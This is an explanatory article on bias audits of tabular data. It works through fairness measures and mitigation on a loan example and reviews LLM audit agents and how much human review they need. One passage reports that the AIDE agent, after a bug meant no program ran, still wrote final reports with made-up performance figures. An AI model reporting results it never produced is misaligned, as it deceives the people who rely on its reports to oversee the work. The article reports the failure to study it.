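# LLM agents that audit tabular data for bias: where automated choices go wrong and how much human review they need

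## What a bias audit of a table involves

A bias audit examines whether a set of decisions about people, or a computer model that makes such decisions, treats some groups worse than others. The data is usually a table with one row per person, such as a loan applicant, job candidate or defendant. An auditor works out what the columns contain, picks the groups to compare, calculates how much the decisions differ between them and, if the gap looks too large, tries to reduce it. For years, people have made these choices themselves and used software only for the arithmetic.

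Large language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots, can now make many of the choices too. *FairAgent* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a web application in which a user uploads a table and a language model proposes the sensitive columns, the outcome to predict and a way to reduce any disparity. The user can overrule the model and needs to know when to do so, because a wrong choice early in an audit makes every later number unreliable.

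### A small loan table

Suppose a lender holds records of 200 past applicants, 100 women and 100 men, and a model that predicts who is creditworthy. The lender approves everyone for whom the model predicts "yes". Four of the rows might look like this:

| Sex | Age | Postcode | Income | Creditworthy | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 34 | 4021 | 31,000 | yes | yes |
| Woman | 51 | 4021 | 27,500 | yes | no |
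| Man | 29 | 4077 | 30,000 | yes | yes |
| Man | 45 | 4077 | 22,000 | no | yes |

Data in this form, with people in rows and facts about them in columns, form a *tabular dataset*. Sex is a *sensitive attribute*, a column that defines the groups whose treatment the audit compares. Age could be another. Many authors call this a "protected attribute". *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) calls the group with a historical advantage "privileged" and the other "unprivileged".

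The *target* is the column the model learns to predict, here creditworthiness. The *favourable label* is the value of the target that benefits the person, here "yes", because a prediction of "yes" brings a loan. If the lender had trained its model to copy its loan officers' past decisions, the target would be the decision column and the favourable label would be "loan approved".

Where neighbourhoods are segregated, a postcode column carries a good deal of information about race, which makes it a *proxy* for race. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) gives this example and warns that a model can stay biased after its developers delete the sensitive column itself. Deleting every correlated column as well may leave the table of little use for prediction.

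### The choices, in order

An audit of the loan table comes down to seven choices, and most of the later ones depend on the earlier ones.

1. What the columns mean. Income may be monthly or yearly. In German Credit, a much-used research dataset, a single column holds both marital status and sex, so an auditor who searches for a column headed "sex" will not find one.
2. Which groups to compare. Age has no natural groups at all. Le Quy and colleagues split German Credit at 25, and 42.1% of the younger group turn out to be "bad" customers against 27.2% of the older. For another dataset they set people aged 25 to 60 against everybody younger or older.
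3. Which outcome to study, and which of its values is the favourable one.
4. Which fairness measure to calculate.
5. Which inputs the model may use. Leaving out sex is simple enough, but somebody also has to decide about postcode.
6. Which mitigation method to apply, meaning a procedure that changes the data, the training or the predictions to reduce a disparity.
7. What to report, including the people whom the calculation left out.

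### Four measures, worked on the loan table

A *fairness measure* is a number that summarises how differently groups fare. The four in commonest use all come from a handful of counts:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Creditworthy | 40 | 50 |
| Creditworthy and approved | 24 | 40 |
| Not creditworthy but approved | 6 | 10 |
| Approved in total | 30 | 50 |

(A real lender seldom learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. The example supposes that it knows.)

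*Statistical parity difference* compares approval rates and nothing else. Write Ŷ = 1 for an approval and P for the share of a group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | women) − P(Ŷ = 1 | men) = 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20

Papers use different conventions for the sign. Bellamy and colleagues subtract the privileged group's rate from the unprivileged group's, as above. Le Quy and colleagues subtract in the opposite order and would get +0.20. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, take the absolute value. The size of the gap is 0.20 in each case, but a reader who does not know the convention cannot tell from the sign which group did worse.

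The *impact ratio* divides the same two rates: 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) gives it a legal definition for hiring software. Under that definition, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group, so the result can never exceed 1. Bellamy and colleagues define a similar measure, disparate impact, as the unprivileged group's rate divided by the privileged group's. That ratio exceeds 1 whenever the group labeled unprivileged has the higher rate.

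*Equal opportunity difference* looks only at people who deserved the loan. With Y = 1 for a creditworthy applicant, it is the gap in true positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | women, Y = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | men, Y = 1) = 24/40 − 40/50 = 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20

or 0.20 in size. That it equals the statistical parity difference is a coincidence of these counts.

*Average odds difference* is the average of the gaps between men and women in true positive rate and false positive rate. The lender approved 6 of the 60 women who were not creditworthy and 10 of the 50 men who were not, so the false positive rates are 0.10 and 0.20, a gap of 0.10. The gap in true positive rate is 0.20, so the average is (0.20 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.15.

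Bellamy and colleagues compute this last measure by averaging the gaps with their signs, so gaps in opposite directions can cancel. Li and colleagues average the absolute values. On the loan table, both methods give a magnitude of 0.15 because women do worse on both counts. If the lender had approved 24 of the 60 uncreditworthy women instead of 6, their false positive rate would be 0.40, and the two gaps would be −0.20 and +0.20. The signed average would then be zero, while the average of absolute values would be 0.20.

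The first two measures ignore the creditworthiness column, and the other two use it. Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, call these families independence and separation, respectively, and describe a third, sufficiency, which starts from the prediction. One sufficiency measure compares the share of approved applicants in each group who were in fact creditworthy. On the loan table that is 24 of 30 women and 40 of 50 men, or 80% each, so this measure shows no disparity. In general, no model can satisfy every definition at once.

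The choice of groups can change a result as much as the choice of formula. A worked example in the Rules of the City of New York, *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, calculates impact ratios for one pool of job applicants in three ways. The lowest ratio is 0.979 by sex and 0.84 by race and ethnicity. When the calculation combines these categories, Native American women have a ratio of 0.789 relative to white men, the group with the highest selection rate. But the pool included only 17 Native American women, of whom the software selected 7, and one more selection would have raised their ratio to about 0.90.

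### Four datasets that recur

Researchers test most methods, and now most audit agents, on a few public tables. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports how many fairness papers used each one: 118 for Adult, 81 for COMPAS, 35 for German Credit and 17 for Law School. The row counts below are from Le Quy and colleagues, before any cleaning.

| Dataset | Contents | Favourable label | Usual sensitive attributes |
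|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 people from US census data of 1994 | income above $50,000 | sex, race, age |
| COMPAS | 7,214 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 2013–2014 | no new offence within two years | race, sex |
| German Credit | 1,000 bank customers, 1973–1975 | good credit | sex, age |
| Law School | 20,798 US law students, surveyed in 1991 | passes the bar exam | race, sex |

The favourable label needs care in COMPAS, a dataset named after a risk-scoring program that US courts use. Bellamy and colleagues set it to "did not recidivate". Le Quy and colleagues instead code rearrest as the positive class, because machine-learning work commonly treats the event of interest as positive. Their simple model has a statistical parity value of −0.34 for race. By their general rule, a negative value means discrimination against the non-protected group, here white defendants, but the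 model predicted rearrest far more often for Black defendants. The value is calculated correctly, but applying the rule points to the wrong group because the positive class in this table is a bad outcome for the person.

### Before, during and after training

Mitigation methods fall into three groups according to when they act. The literature calls them pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing.

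Reweighing acts before training. It leaves every row as it is but makes some rows count for more, until group and target are statistically unrelated. The weight of a row is

P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

In the loan table, 90 of the 200 applicants are creditworthy, 40 women and 50 men. If sex made no difference, we would expect 45 in each group. Each creditworthy woman therefore gets a weight of 45/40 = 1.125 and each creditworthy man 45/50 = 0.90. Applicants who are not creditworthy get 55/60 ≈ 0.92 if they are women and 55/50 = 1.10 if they are men. In the weighted table, both groups have the same rate of creditworthiness. Bellamy and colleagues found that reweighing the Adult dataset cut the statistical parity difference between women and men in held-out data from −0.2021 to −0.0119. Those figures measure the gap in the data. A model trained on weighted data can still produce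 a larger gap in its predictions, which an auditor has to measure separately.

Adversarial training uses two opposing models during training. The first predicts creditworthiness, and the second, the adversary, predicts the applicant's sex from the first model's predictions alone. On the lender's present decisions, an adversary that predicts "man" for each approval and "woman" for each refusal is right about 50 approved men and 70 refused women, or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The first model is trained to make accurate predictions that reveal as little as possible about the applicant's sex.

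The third kind of method changes the model's predictions without changing the model. Reject option classification, for example, changes only predictions near the decision boundary, where the model is least certain. If the cut-off is a score of 0.50 and the band runs from 0.45 to 0.55, a woman with 0.47 now gets the loan and a man with 0.53 does not. The lender therefore has to know each applicant's sex when making the decision. When Bellamy and colleagues tried the method on Adult, it improved fairness considerably but reduced accuracy significantly. They describe it as a decent choice on average, "although it is brittle".

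The choice of mitigation method often depends on what the auditor can access. A lender that bought its model from a vendor may be unable to change the data or the training, so it can only adjust the predictions. Developers who can choose freely seem to prefer to intervene in training, which was the most common approach in the 204 public code repositories using fairness libraries that Das and colleagues examined. As Weerts, Dudík and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fairlearn*, nobody can fully "de-bias" a system, and sometimes the right choice is not to deploy it.

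### From toolkits to agents

*AI Fairness 360* (AIF360) and *Fairlearn* are papers about free software libraries of the same names. AIF360 came from IBM and offered more than 70 measures and nine mitigation algorithms at its release. Fairlearn began at Microsoft. Both are fixed toolkits in which a person makes every choice. Before AIF360 can load a raw file, the user must specify the input columns, the label column, the protected columns, the values that mark the privileged group, and the favourable label. Fairlearn's main measuring tool needs the true outcomes, the predictions and the sensitive columns. The software then calculates what the user requested, whether or not the request makes sense.

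People find bias audits hard. The designers of AIF360's web demonstration at first had visitors pick a dataset, one or two protected attributes and a measure, but dropped this step because it overwhelmed even visitors who knew the field. Das and colleagues reviewed 4,212 issue reports and comments on 13 fairness libraries and concluded that users in general lack the expertise to apply the methods effectively or check the results.

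An agent fills in those blanks itself. On its own, a language model only produces text. In an agent, the surrounding program gives the model a set of tools, such as a function that loads a file or a place to run code. The model writes a request, the program executes it and returns the result as text, and the model uses that result to write its next request, continuing until it writes its report. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no standard definition of the term. OpenAI's definition emphasizes completing tasks independently, and Anthropic's emphasizes that the model directs its own process and use of tools. Here, an *audit agent* is a language model that plans and runs a bias audit by calling tools or by writing and running code. It may well call AIF360 or Fairlearn for the calculations, so the formulas need not change.

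Dai and colleagues present FairAgent as a way to manage without deep technical expertise. This makes such systems appealing, but a user who could not have chosen a fairness measure unaided will struggle to notice that the agent chose the wrong one.

### Three levels of supervision

How much a person checks an agent's work is separate from how capable the agent is. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can set autonomy deliberately. They can require a capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a narrow task. The paper distinguishes five roles for the user, from an operator who drives the work to an observer who can only read the logs and press an emergency stop, but three levels are enough for audits.

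Under *approval of every step*, the agent stops after each proposal until a person agrees. Under *checkpoints at chosen steps*, it stops only where someone has decided that a mistake would be serious, for example after it proposes the sensitive attributes and the target. FairAgent is closest to this level, since its users can review the proposed attributes and substitute their own. In either case, the person may accept the proposal at each stop or replace it, which is called an *override*. Under *review of the final report only*, the agent runs to the end and the person sees the result.

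Approving every step takes a great deal of attention, and Feng and colleagues warn that disengaged users drift into "meaningless rubber stamping". Checkpoints require less attention, but they have to fall in the right places. Feng and colleagues doubt that an agent can reliably tell which of its own actions are consequential, which is a reason for people to set the checkpoints in advance instead of leaving the choice to the model.

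Final review takes the least work of any level of human review, but it shows the reviewer the least about the agent's choices. An agent can compute statistical parity difference from a dataset's labels or a model's predictions. In the loan table, the gap between men and women is 0.20 for approvals but 0.10 for creditworthiness (40 women against 50 men). If the agent measured the wrong column, a reviewer who saw only "statistical parity difference: 0.10" in the finished report could not tell.

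## How an agent carries out a whole audit

FairAgent (Dai et al., October 2025) covers all the choices between an uploaded file and a trained model whose disparity is near a limit the user sets. It has a little less freedom than the word "agent" suggests. The steps run in a fixed order, a language model makes some of the decisions within them, and ordinary code does the counting and training.

| Step | Language model | Ordinary code | User |
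|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical profile | Interprets the columns | Computes distributions, missing values, correlations | Reads the result |
| Contextual analysis | Proposes sensitive attributes and target | | Accepts or replaces them |
| Preprocessing | Role unclear | Encodes, rescales, fills in missing values | No specific control described |
| Baseline model | Suggests a fairness measure | Trains ordinary models, measures disparity | Accepts or replaces the measure |
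| Mitigation | Suggests a method | Trains the new model | Accepts or replaces the method |
| Tuning | | Searches for better settings | Sets the disparity limit |

The user also chooses which company's language model to run.

### From the uploaded file to the proposed columns

Suppose the lender from the loan example uploads its table. Statistical code counts the rows and columns, computes the distribution of each column, correlates the columns with one another and looks for missing values. FairAgent also describes what each column means, presumably using the language model. The program shows all of this to the user and gives it to the model as context for the later steps, so a misreading, such as mistaking yearly income for monthly, can affect those steps too.

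FairAgent's profile reports missing values by demographic subgroup, but FairAgent does not propose the demographic columns until the next step. Dai and colleagues do not explain how it identifies the subgroups before then. If it relies on column names, it would miss sex in German Credit.

In the contextual analysis, the model combines the profile with general knowledge about discrimination to recommend a target and sensitive attributes, such as gender, race, age or disability status. For the loan table, we would expect it to recommend sex and age as sensitive attributes. The target is harder to choose because "Creditworthy" and "Approved" are both plausible, and only the lender knows which outcome it wants to audit. The user can accept or replace the recommendations, and later steps use the columns the user chooses.

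Dai and colleagues do not specify whether the program stops here until the user responds. This matters because a user can easily skip past an editable setting, whereas a required stop at least forces a click.

*Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML* (2026), a study of programs that build prediction models automatically, recommends using users' domain knowledge to choose the sensitive attributes and fairness measures. In FairAgent, users apply that knowledge only by correcting the agent's suggestion, and a user who has no firm view beforehand will probably leave it unchanged.

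### Filling the gaps and training a first model

Next, FairAgent prepares the table for training. It turns each category column into a set of yes/no columns, puts numbers on a common scale and fills in missing values. It can fill a gap with an average that takes the person's demographic subgroup into account.

The method used to fill in missing values is easy to overlook. Suppose recorded income averages 28,000 for women and 32,000 for men, with equal numbers of each, and one woman's income is missing. The overall average would give her 30,000 and the women's average 28,000. Using the women's average preserves the income gap in the data but makes her filled-in income depend on her sex, so a model that never sees the sex column would still receive some of that information through income. Either method can be defended, but a reviewer should at least know which one the program used. Dai and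 colleagues describe controls for the attributes, the measure and the mitigation method, but none specifically for missing values.

The code then trains conventional models such as logistic regression, keeps the one that performs best and measures its disparity. The user later judges any improvement against this baseline. FairAgent offers two measures of disparity, demographic parity and equalized odds. In most of the literature, demographic parity is another name for statistical parity, but Dai and colleagues list statistical parity separately as something a programmer could add.

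Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, so a program has to combine two gaps into one number. On the loan table the gaps are 0.20 and 0.10. Le Quy and colleagues add them, which gives 0.30. Averaging them gives 0.15, and taking the larger gives 0.20. A limit of 0.05 is twice as strict when the gaps are added as when they are averaged, but Dai and colleagues do not give their formula, so a user who sets that limit cannot tell from the paper how strict it is.

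### Mitigation and tuning

FairAgent suggests a mitigation method, and the user can accept it or choose another. The options include reweighing, adversarial training and reject option classification. Two others are the disparate impact remover, which edits input values so that they reveal less about a person's group, and the prejudice remover, which adds a penalty for discrimination to the training objective.

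The language model never predicts who will repay a loan, which seems the right way to divide the work. In a rival approach, a language model classifies each person directly from a prompt that includes some example rows. Li and colleagues found that conventional mitigation methods consistently outperformed this approach on real tables.

In the last step, the code tunes the model's hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training. In adversarial training, one such setting is how heavily the adversary's success counts against the predictor. The code tries different settings to look for the most accurate model whose disparity meets the user's limit, within a tolerance. It shows the user how accuracy and disparity changed during the search and compares the tuned model with the baseline.

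### Forty results on two datasets

Dai and colleagues tested the system on Adult and Law School, with a limit of 0.05 and a tolerance of 0.01. They ran it with five language models, all from 2024 or early 2025: Gemini 2.0, GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-V2. For each they tried adversarial training and constrained learning, which writes the disparity limit into the training problem itself. With two datasets and two measures, that makes 40 results. Across the five models, they ranged as follows:

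| | Adversarial: accuracy | Adversarial: disparity | Constrained: accuracy | Constrained: disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, demographic parity | 0.818–0.839 | 0.043–0.050 | 0.842–0.844 | 0.048–0.054 |
| Adult, equalized odds | 0.840–0.848 | 0.045–0.058 | 0.850–0.851 | 0.047–0.055 |
| Law School, demographic parity | 0.725–0.907 | 0.048–0.060 | 0.900–0.901 | 0.051–0.052 |
| Law School, equalized odds | 0.895–0.906 | 0.041–0.053 | 0.897–0.901 | 0.051–0.055 |

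Every disparity falls between 0.04 and 0.06, and 23 of the 40 are above 0.05, so more than half the results met the limit only because of the tolerance. The tuner evidently brings disparity to about the limit and reduces it no further. In a further experiment, Dai and colleagues raised the limit from 0.02 to 0.09, and the disparity of the trained model stayed within about 0.005 of it. The tuner therefore controls disparity well, but the size of the remaining gap depends almost entirely on the limit the user sets.

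With one exception, the choice of language model made little difference. Under constrained learning, the five models never differed by more than 0.004 in accuracy on the same task. Under adversarial training, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 produced identical figures on Law School with demographic parity (accuracy 0.8986, disparity 0.0483). This is probably because the experiment left the language model little to decide. Dai and colleagues compared the models under the same measure, limit and type of mitigation, and ordinary code did the training. The 40 results therefore mostly test the tuner and are weak evidence that FairAgent works with any model.

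### One bad result, and what a trivial model would score

The exception is Gemini 2.0 on Law School. With adversarial training and demographic parity, its accuracy was 0.725, while the other four models reached about 0.90. Gemini 2.0 scored 0.900 on the same data and measure under constrained learning, so the most likely explanation is a training run that went wrong. Dai and colleagues do not comment on the low score, and they describe the results as a whole as "preserving good accuracy".

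How bad is 0.725? In the version of Law School that Le Quy and colleagues describe, 18,505 of the 20,798 students passed the bar exam, a ratio of 8.07 to 1. A model that predicts "pass" for every student, without looking at a single column, would be right 89.0% of the time. Its disparity would be exactly zero on both measures, because it treats everybody alike. (Dai and colleagues cite about 27,000 students and do not name their file, so the figure for their data may differ somewhat.)

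The best of FairAgent's Law School models, with an accuracy of 0.907, is 1.7 percentage points above that baseline, while the Gemini model is 16.5 points below it. The Gemini model was wrong about 27.5% of students. Only 11.0% of students failed the exam, so at least 16.5% must have passed but been predicted to fail. Yet the model's disparity was 0.0497, inside the limit, so a user who looked only at the fairness figure would have accepted it.

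Le Quy and colleagues trained plain logistic regression on 15 datasets, and on three of them the model gave everyone the same prediction. On one of the three, a table of Open University students, it predicted that every student would pass, which gave an accuracy of 0.675 and no disparity. A reviewer can catch such a model by comparing its accuracy with the share of the most common outcome. Balanced accuracy also helps. It is the average of the rates at which a model correctly identifies passes and failures, and it is 0.5 for any model that predicts the same thing for everyone. Le Quy and colleagues' Law School model had an accuracy of 0.907 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.626.

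That model, which had no mitigation, also had a gap of 0.194 between the predicted pass rates of white and non-white students. FairAgent with DeepSeek-V2 matched its accuracy with a disparity of 0.054. If both figures compare racial groups, the reduction is impressive and came with no apparent loss of accuracy. However, Dai and colleagues do not state which sensitive attribute they used on either dataset, and their results tables omit the disparity of the baseline models. On Adult, the unmitigated model of Le Quy and colleagues had a gap of 0.056 between men and women, which would already have satisfied FairAgent's limit and tolerance. Its accuracy was only 0.786, so FairAgent's models are clearly better predictors, but we cannot tell how much disparity FairAgent removed.

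### What the experiments left out

Dai and colleagues do not report which sensitive attributes or targets each language model suggested, or how often a suggestion was wrong, so their experiments do not show whether the models proposed the right columns. Even a perfect score on these two datasets would be weak evidence that a model could choose the right columns in the lender's private table. Many published papers name sex and race as the sensitive attributes in Adult, and a language model's training data probably includes some of them, but no such papers exist for the lender's table.

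The experiments also involved no users, so they do not show whether people notice and override bad suggestions. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, a September 2026 study of 71 people auditing shopping chatbots, gives some reason to doubt that they do, because AI assistance made the auditors rely more on AI-written assessments and reports.

Dai and colleagues write in their abstract that their experiments demonstrate significant performance improvements while "significantly reducing development time and expertise requirements". They did not time any users or compare novices with experts. The claim is plausible, since FairAgent users write no code, but a fair test would compare the hours a competent person spends checking the agent's choices with the hours the same person needs with an ordinary toolkit.

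### Other designs

*FairSense-AgentiX* (Narayanan, Sekhon and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent system that handles tables quite differently. The *Journal of Open Source Software* published the paper on October 30, 2026. The platform comes from the Vector Institute, a Canadian research organisation, which advertises analysis of "text, images, and datasets" on the project's home page.

FairSense-AgentiX accepts datasets, but no step calculates approval rates for women and men from a loan table. According to the Vector Institute's *Architecture*, the program sends every input of type CSV, a common file format for tables, to a risk assessment. The assessment turns text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the most similar entries in a collection of more than 280 known AI risks and attaches recommendations to each. The example headed "Risk Assessment (CSV/Dataset)"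 in the Vector Institute's *Getting Started with FairSense-AgentiX* is a paragraph about a company that plans to screen résumés and contains no data. The scores in the output measure how closely each risk matches the description, according to the Vector Institute's *API Reference*. The platform may still be useful for working out what could go wrong with a lending model.

FairAgent lets a user change the proposals, whereas FairSense-AgentiX uses software to check the output. For text and images, a language model grades the analysis from 0 to 100, and a grade below 75 can trigger another attempt. For risk assessments, fixed rules check for problems such as duplicates and a lack of variety. The user can follow the steps on a live timeline, but the workflow never requires a person's approval.

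*FAIRTOPIA* (Vakali and Dimitriadis, 2025) proposes bringing people back into the process. It describes three agents, one each for the stages before, during and after training, which form a layer between the ordinary machine-learning process and a store of knowledge about human and computational bias. Vakali and Dimitriadis want human oversight "carefully embedded in all the proposed layers", but people would take part only when the agents' own guardrails indicate a need. An agent that overlooks a problem would therefore also fail to call the person who might have spotted it. Feng and colleagues' doubts about agents' judgement give reason to expect this weakness.

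FAIRTOPIA is a position paper and reports no trial. In its central procedure, as printed, the agents repeat their cycle while the fairness goals are unmet *or* the number of attempts is below the maximum. Because the condition uses "or", agents that never meet the goals never stop.

Other work gives the language model a smaller role. *Ablation Study of a Fairness Auditing Agentic System for Bias Mitigation* (2026) describes two agents for clinical data, one of which recommends measures and sensitive attributes. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) describes a tool that estimates the extent to which a sensitive attribute causes a difference in outcomes. A language model then explains the estimates to non-expert users.

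At the opposite extreme, general machine-learning agents write their own code from a short instruction. Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026), in *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, asked two of them, AIDE and MLZero, to build skin cancer classifiers that work equally well on light and dark skin. The agents used images with a table of skin-tone labels, and ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and some smaller language models from 2025. Each agent made 28 attempts, seven for each of four increasingly detailed instructions.

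When the instruction was only "Be fair towards skin tone", AIDE's programs never read the skin-tone column. When the instruction included a fairness measure, three of seven programs correctly monitored fairness and tried to improve it. All seven did so once the instruction included a list of possible methods, but the results were no fairer, often because the classifier did little better than chance on the darkest skin. FairAgent avoids some of these problems by building the fairness measurement into its code, so a user does not have to know to ask for it.

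Fixed code also offers some protection against a worse failure that Richter and colleagues found. Because of a bug, some of AIDE's runs finished without successfully executing any program, but the agent still wrote final reports with made-up performance figures. Anyone who reviews an agent that writes its own code should therefore ask for the logs and confirm that each number in the report came from a program that ran.

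## Profiling the data and measuring bias in it

FairAgent uses ordinary code to compute the statistical profile of a table and a language model to interpret the result. BiasInspector, the system presented in *BIASINSPECTOR* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025), gives the language model more to do, letting it decide which columns to examine, how to clean them and which statistics to calculate. BiasInspector does not train a prediction model or mitigate bias, so it covers only the start of an audit, but in far more detail than FairAgent does.

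The user supplies a table and a question. The question can be as loose as whether insurance type affects the allocation of medical resources, or it can name two columns and the statistic to use. A primary agent talks to the user, makes a plan and calls the tools, while an advisor agent reviews the plan, the choice of tools and the conclusions and suggests changes. In the published tests, both agents ran on the same language model, so the advisor may well be prone to the same errors as the primary agent.

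The agents have 46 ready-made tools. Seven load and clean data, 25 measure bias and nine draw charts. The other five do jobs such as asking the user questions, running code the agent has written and producing a PDF report.

### From column types to a statistic

The agent has to work out early on what type of data each column holds, because the type determines which statistics make sense. Li, Ma and colleagues sort the 25 measuring tools into five sets of five:

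| Columns examined | Example from the loan table | Some of the five statistics |
|---|---|---|
| One category column | Sex | Ratio of largest to smallest category, entropy |
| One number column | Income | Skewness, share of outliers |
| Two category columns | Sex and approval | Statistical parity, Cramér's V |
| A category and a number | Sex and income | Cohen's d, average causal effect |
| Two number columns | Age and income | Pearson correlation, mutual information |

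Different measures of bias by sex give different numbers for the lender's 80 approvals. The statistical parity tool compares the 30% approval rate of women with the 50% rate of men using a z-score, which measures the gap relative to the variation expected from chance. By the usual formula, the z-score is about 2.9. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, is 0.20. Elift, a group's approval rate divided by the overall rate of 40%, is 0.75 for women and 1.25 for men. The total variation distance between women's outcomes and everybody's is 0.10.

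All of these figures are correct, but they are on different scales, so somebody has to set a separate cut-off for each before an agent can call the result "mild" or "severe". The z-score also rises with the number of applicants. With 20,000 applicants instead of 200 and the same approval rates, it would be about 29, although the lender would be treating women no worse.

Mistaking a column's type can invalidate the analysis that follows. For example, an agent that reads the postcodes 4021 and 4077 as numbers may calculate their skewness or correlate them with income. The code will run without errors, but the results will be meaningless because a higher postcode doesn't represent a larger amount of anything. An agent that treats postcode as a category can at least check whether applicants from some postcodes get fewer loans.

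The ready-made tools also analyze only one or two columns at a time. Equal opportunity difference needs three (sex, creditworthiness and approval), and none of the 25 tools calculates it.

For anything the tools do not cover, the agent has a library of 100 methods that Li, Ma and colleagues collected from the research literature. The agent uses *retrieval*, which means giving a model passages from a document collection before it answers. One tool lists the purpose of every method, and another fetches the steps of the method the agent picks. If a ready-made function exists, the agent calls it. Otherwise, it writes code from the steps and runs it. Reviewers should check those results more closely because no person has tested the code.

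Some of the library's sources do not concern people. In one entry, the ratio of the largest category's size to the smallest's counts as "significant" bias above 10 and "extreme" bias above 100. The entry's source is a paper on choosing terms for text classification.

Language models in general still struggle to choose a suitable method. *StatABench* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) has 404 short questions on 18 statistical topics and 30 open modelling tasks adapted from professional competitions. The best agent framework averaged 61.86 on the open tasks, and Zhu and colleagues list decisions about method among the persistent weaknesses.

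### What a score of 77.5% means

To test BiasInspector, Li, Ma and colleagues wrote 100 questions about five datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, a table of hospital admissions and a table of school students. Of these, 37 ask about the distribution of a single column and 39 about the relationship between columns. The other 24 leave the kind of bias for the agent to work out. For each question the agent chooses one of five levels, from "most balanced" to "most biased". If xᵢ is the agent's level on question i and yᵢ the reference level, the score over n questions is

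S = (1/n) × Σ (1 − |xᵢ − yᵢ| / 4) × 100%

An exact answer earns 100%, an answer one level off earns 75%, and an answer at the wrong end of the scale earns nothing.

The experiment compared BiasInspector, with and without its advisor, to two simpler agents. One was a ReAct agent, a standard design in which a model alternates between reasoning and calling tools. It had the same tools as BiasInspector. The other, a self-reflection agent, could read the data but had no measuring tools. Each ran on GPT-4o and on Llama 3.3 70B, both released in 2024.

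| Score (%) | Two agents | One agent | ReAct | No measuring tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all questions | 77.5 | 76.5 | 67.7 | 60.6 |
| – one column | 84.5 | 86.5 | 73.0 | 60.1 |
| – relationship | 72.7 | 64.8 | 60.9 | 59.5 |
| – kind not stated | 76.0 | 81.3 | 72.9 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, all questions | 72.0 | 71.5 | 63.1 | 66.7 |
| – one column | 74.3 | 72.3 | 77.0 | 66.9 |
| – relationship | 71.8 | 70.5 | 55.1 | 63.5 |
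| – kind not stated | 68.8 | 70.8 | 55.2 | 71.9 |

The "accuracy of up to 78%" that Li, Ma and colleagues report as the best result measures how close the agent's answers were to the correct level, not how many were exactly right. A score of 77.5% corresponds to an average error of 4 × (1 − 0.775) = 0.9 of a level, so an agent could get that score by answering only ten questions in 100 exactly right and missing the other 90 by one level.

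The score also looks less impressive when compared with trivial strategies. If the reference levels were spread evenly over the five levels, an agent that always chose the middle one would be off by 1.2 levels on average and score 70%. Choosing at random would score 60%, about what GPT-4o scored without measuring tools. If the reference levels were instead split evenly among the three most biased levels, always answering "level 4" would score 83% and beat every agent in the table. Li, Ma and colleagues do not report how the reference levels are distributed, so we cannot tell how much of the 77.5% reflects skill.

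The case for a second agent is not very strong either. On GPT-4o, the pair leads the single agent by one percentage point overall, or about four levels in total over 100 questions. The single agent did better on single columns and on questions that did not state the kind of bias. The pair did clearly better on relationships between columns, by 7.9 points or about a third of a level per question. Audits mostly involve such relationships, so the second agent may be worth using for them, but the lead shrinks to 1.3 points on Llama, and I would not base a review policy on it.

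Tools did not help every model either. With Llama, the agent without measuring tools outscored the ReAct agent overall and scored highest of the four designs on questions that didn't state the kind of bias. Today's models would presumably use the tools more reliably, but they would still be scored against the same reference answers.

### Whether the reference level measures bias

Li, Ma and colleagues calculated the correct bias level for each question rather than having an expert decide it. They computed five statistics on the relevant column or columns, converted each result to a level using their own cut-offs, and took the highest of the five. They tuned the cut-offs on artificial datasets built to be more or less biased.

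Taking the maximum means that a single sensitive statistic can set the reference level even when the other four are lower. If four indicate level 2 and one indicates level 4, the reference is 4, and an agent that sensibly answers "2" scores 50%. BiasInspector also appears to have the same five statistics among its tools, so an agent could get a perfect score on any dataset by running all five and reporting the highest level. The benchmark measures agreement with a particular set of tools, which is useful for finding bugs but provides little evidence of whether an agent recognises discrimination.

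A more basic problem is that the 37 questions about single columns, such as whether some age groups or marital statuses dominate the table, don't measure how anyone is treated. Incomes are skewed almost everywhere because a few people earn a great deal, so a skewed income column isn't evidence about how women are treated. Group sizes are no better as evidence. The loan table has 100 women and 100 men, yet the lender approves far fewer women. Another lender might work in a region where 2% of people belong to an ethnic minority and approve minority applicants at the same rate as everyone else. Its ratio of largest to smallest group would be 49, which counts as "significant" bias under the library's cut-off.

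Group sizes are still worth knowing, because estimates for a small group are unreliable and a model may learn to predict badly for it. A group can also make up a smaller share of the table than of the population the table is supposed to represent, perhaps because the lender's advertising never reached its members. To detect this, an auditor needs to compare the table with an outside source, such as a census, which a measure of skewness does not do. A profile should report group sizes as plain counts and reserve the word "bias" for differences in treatment or outcome.

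An auditor can easily overlook what a table contains, as the benchmark's COMPAS file shows. The file has 60,843 rows, while the version most fairness papers use covers 7,214 defendants. Its columns include an assessment number and the name of a scale, so each row appears to be one score rather than one person, and counting rows by sex would not count people. No column records whether the person reoffended, so an auditor cannot compute any measure that needs the true outcome.

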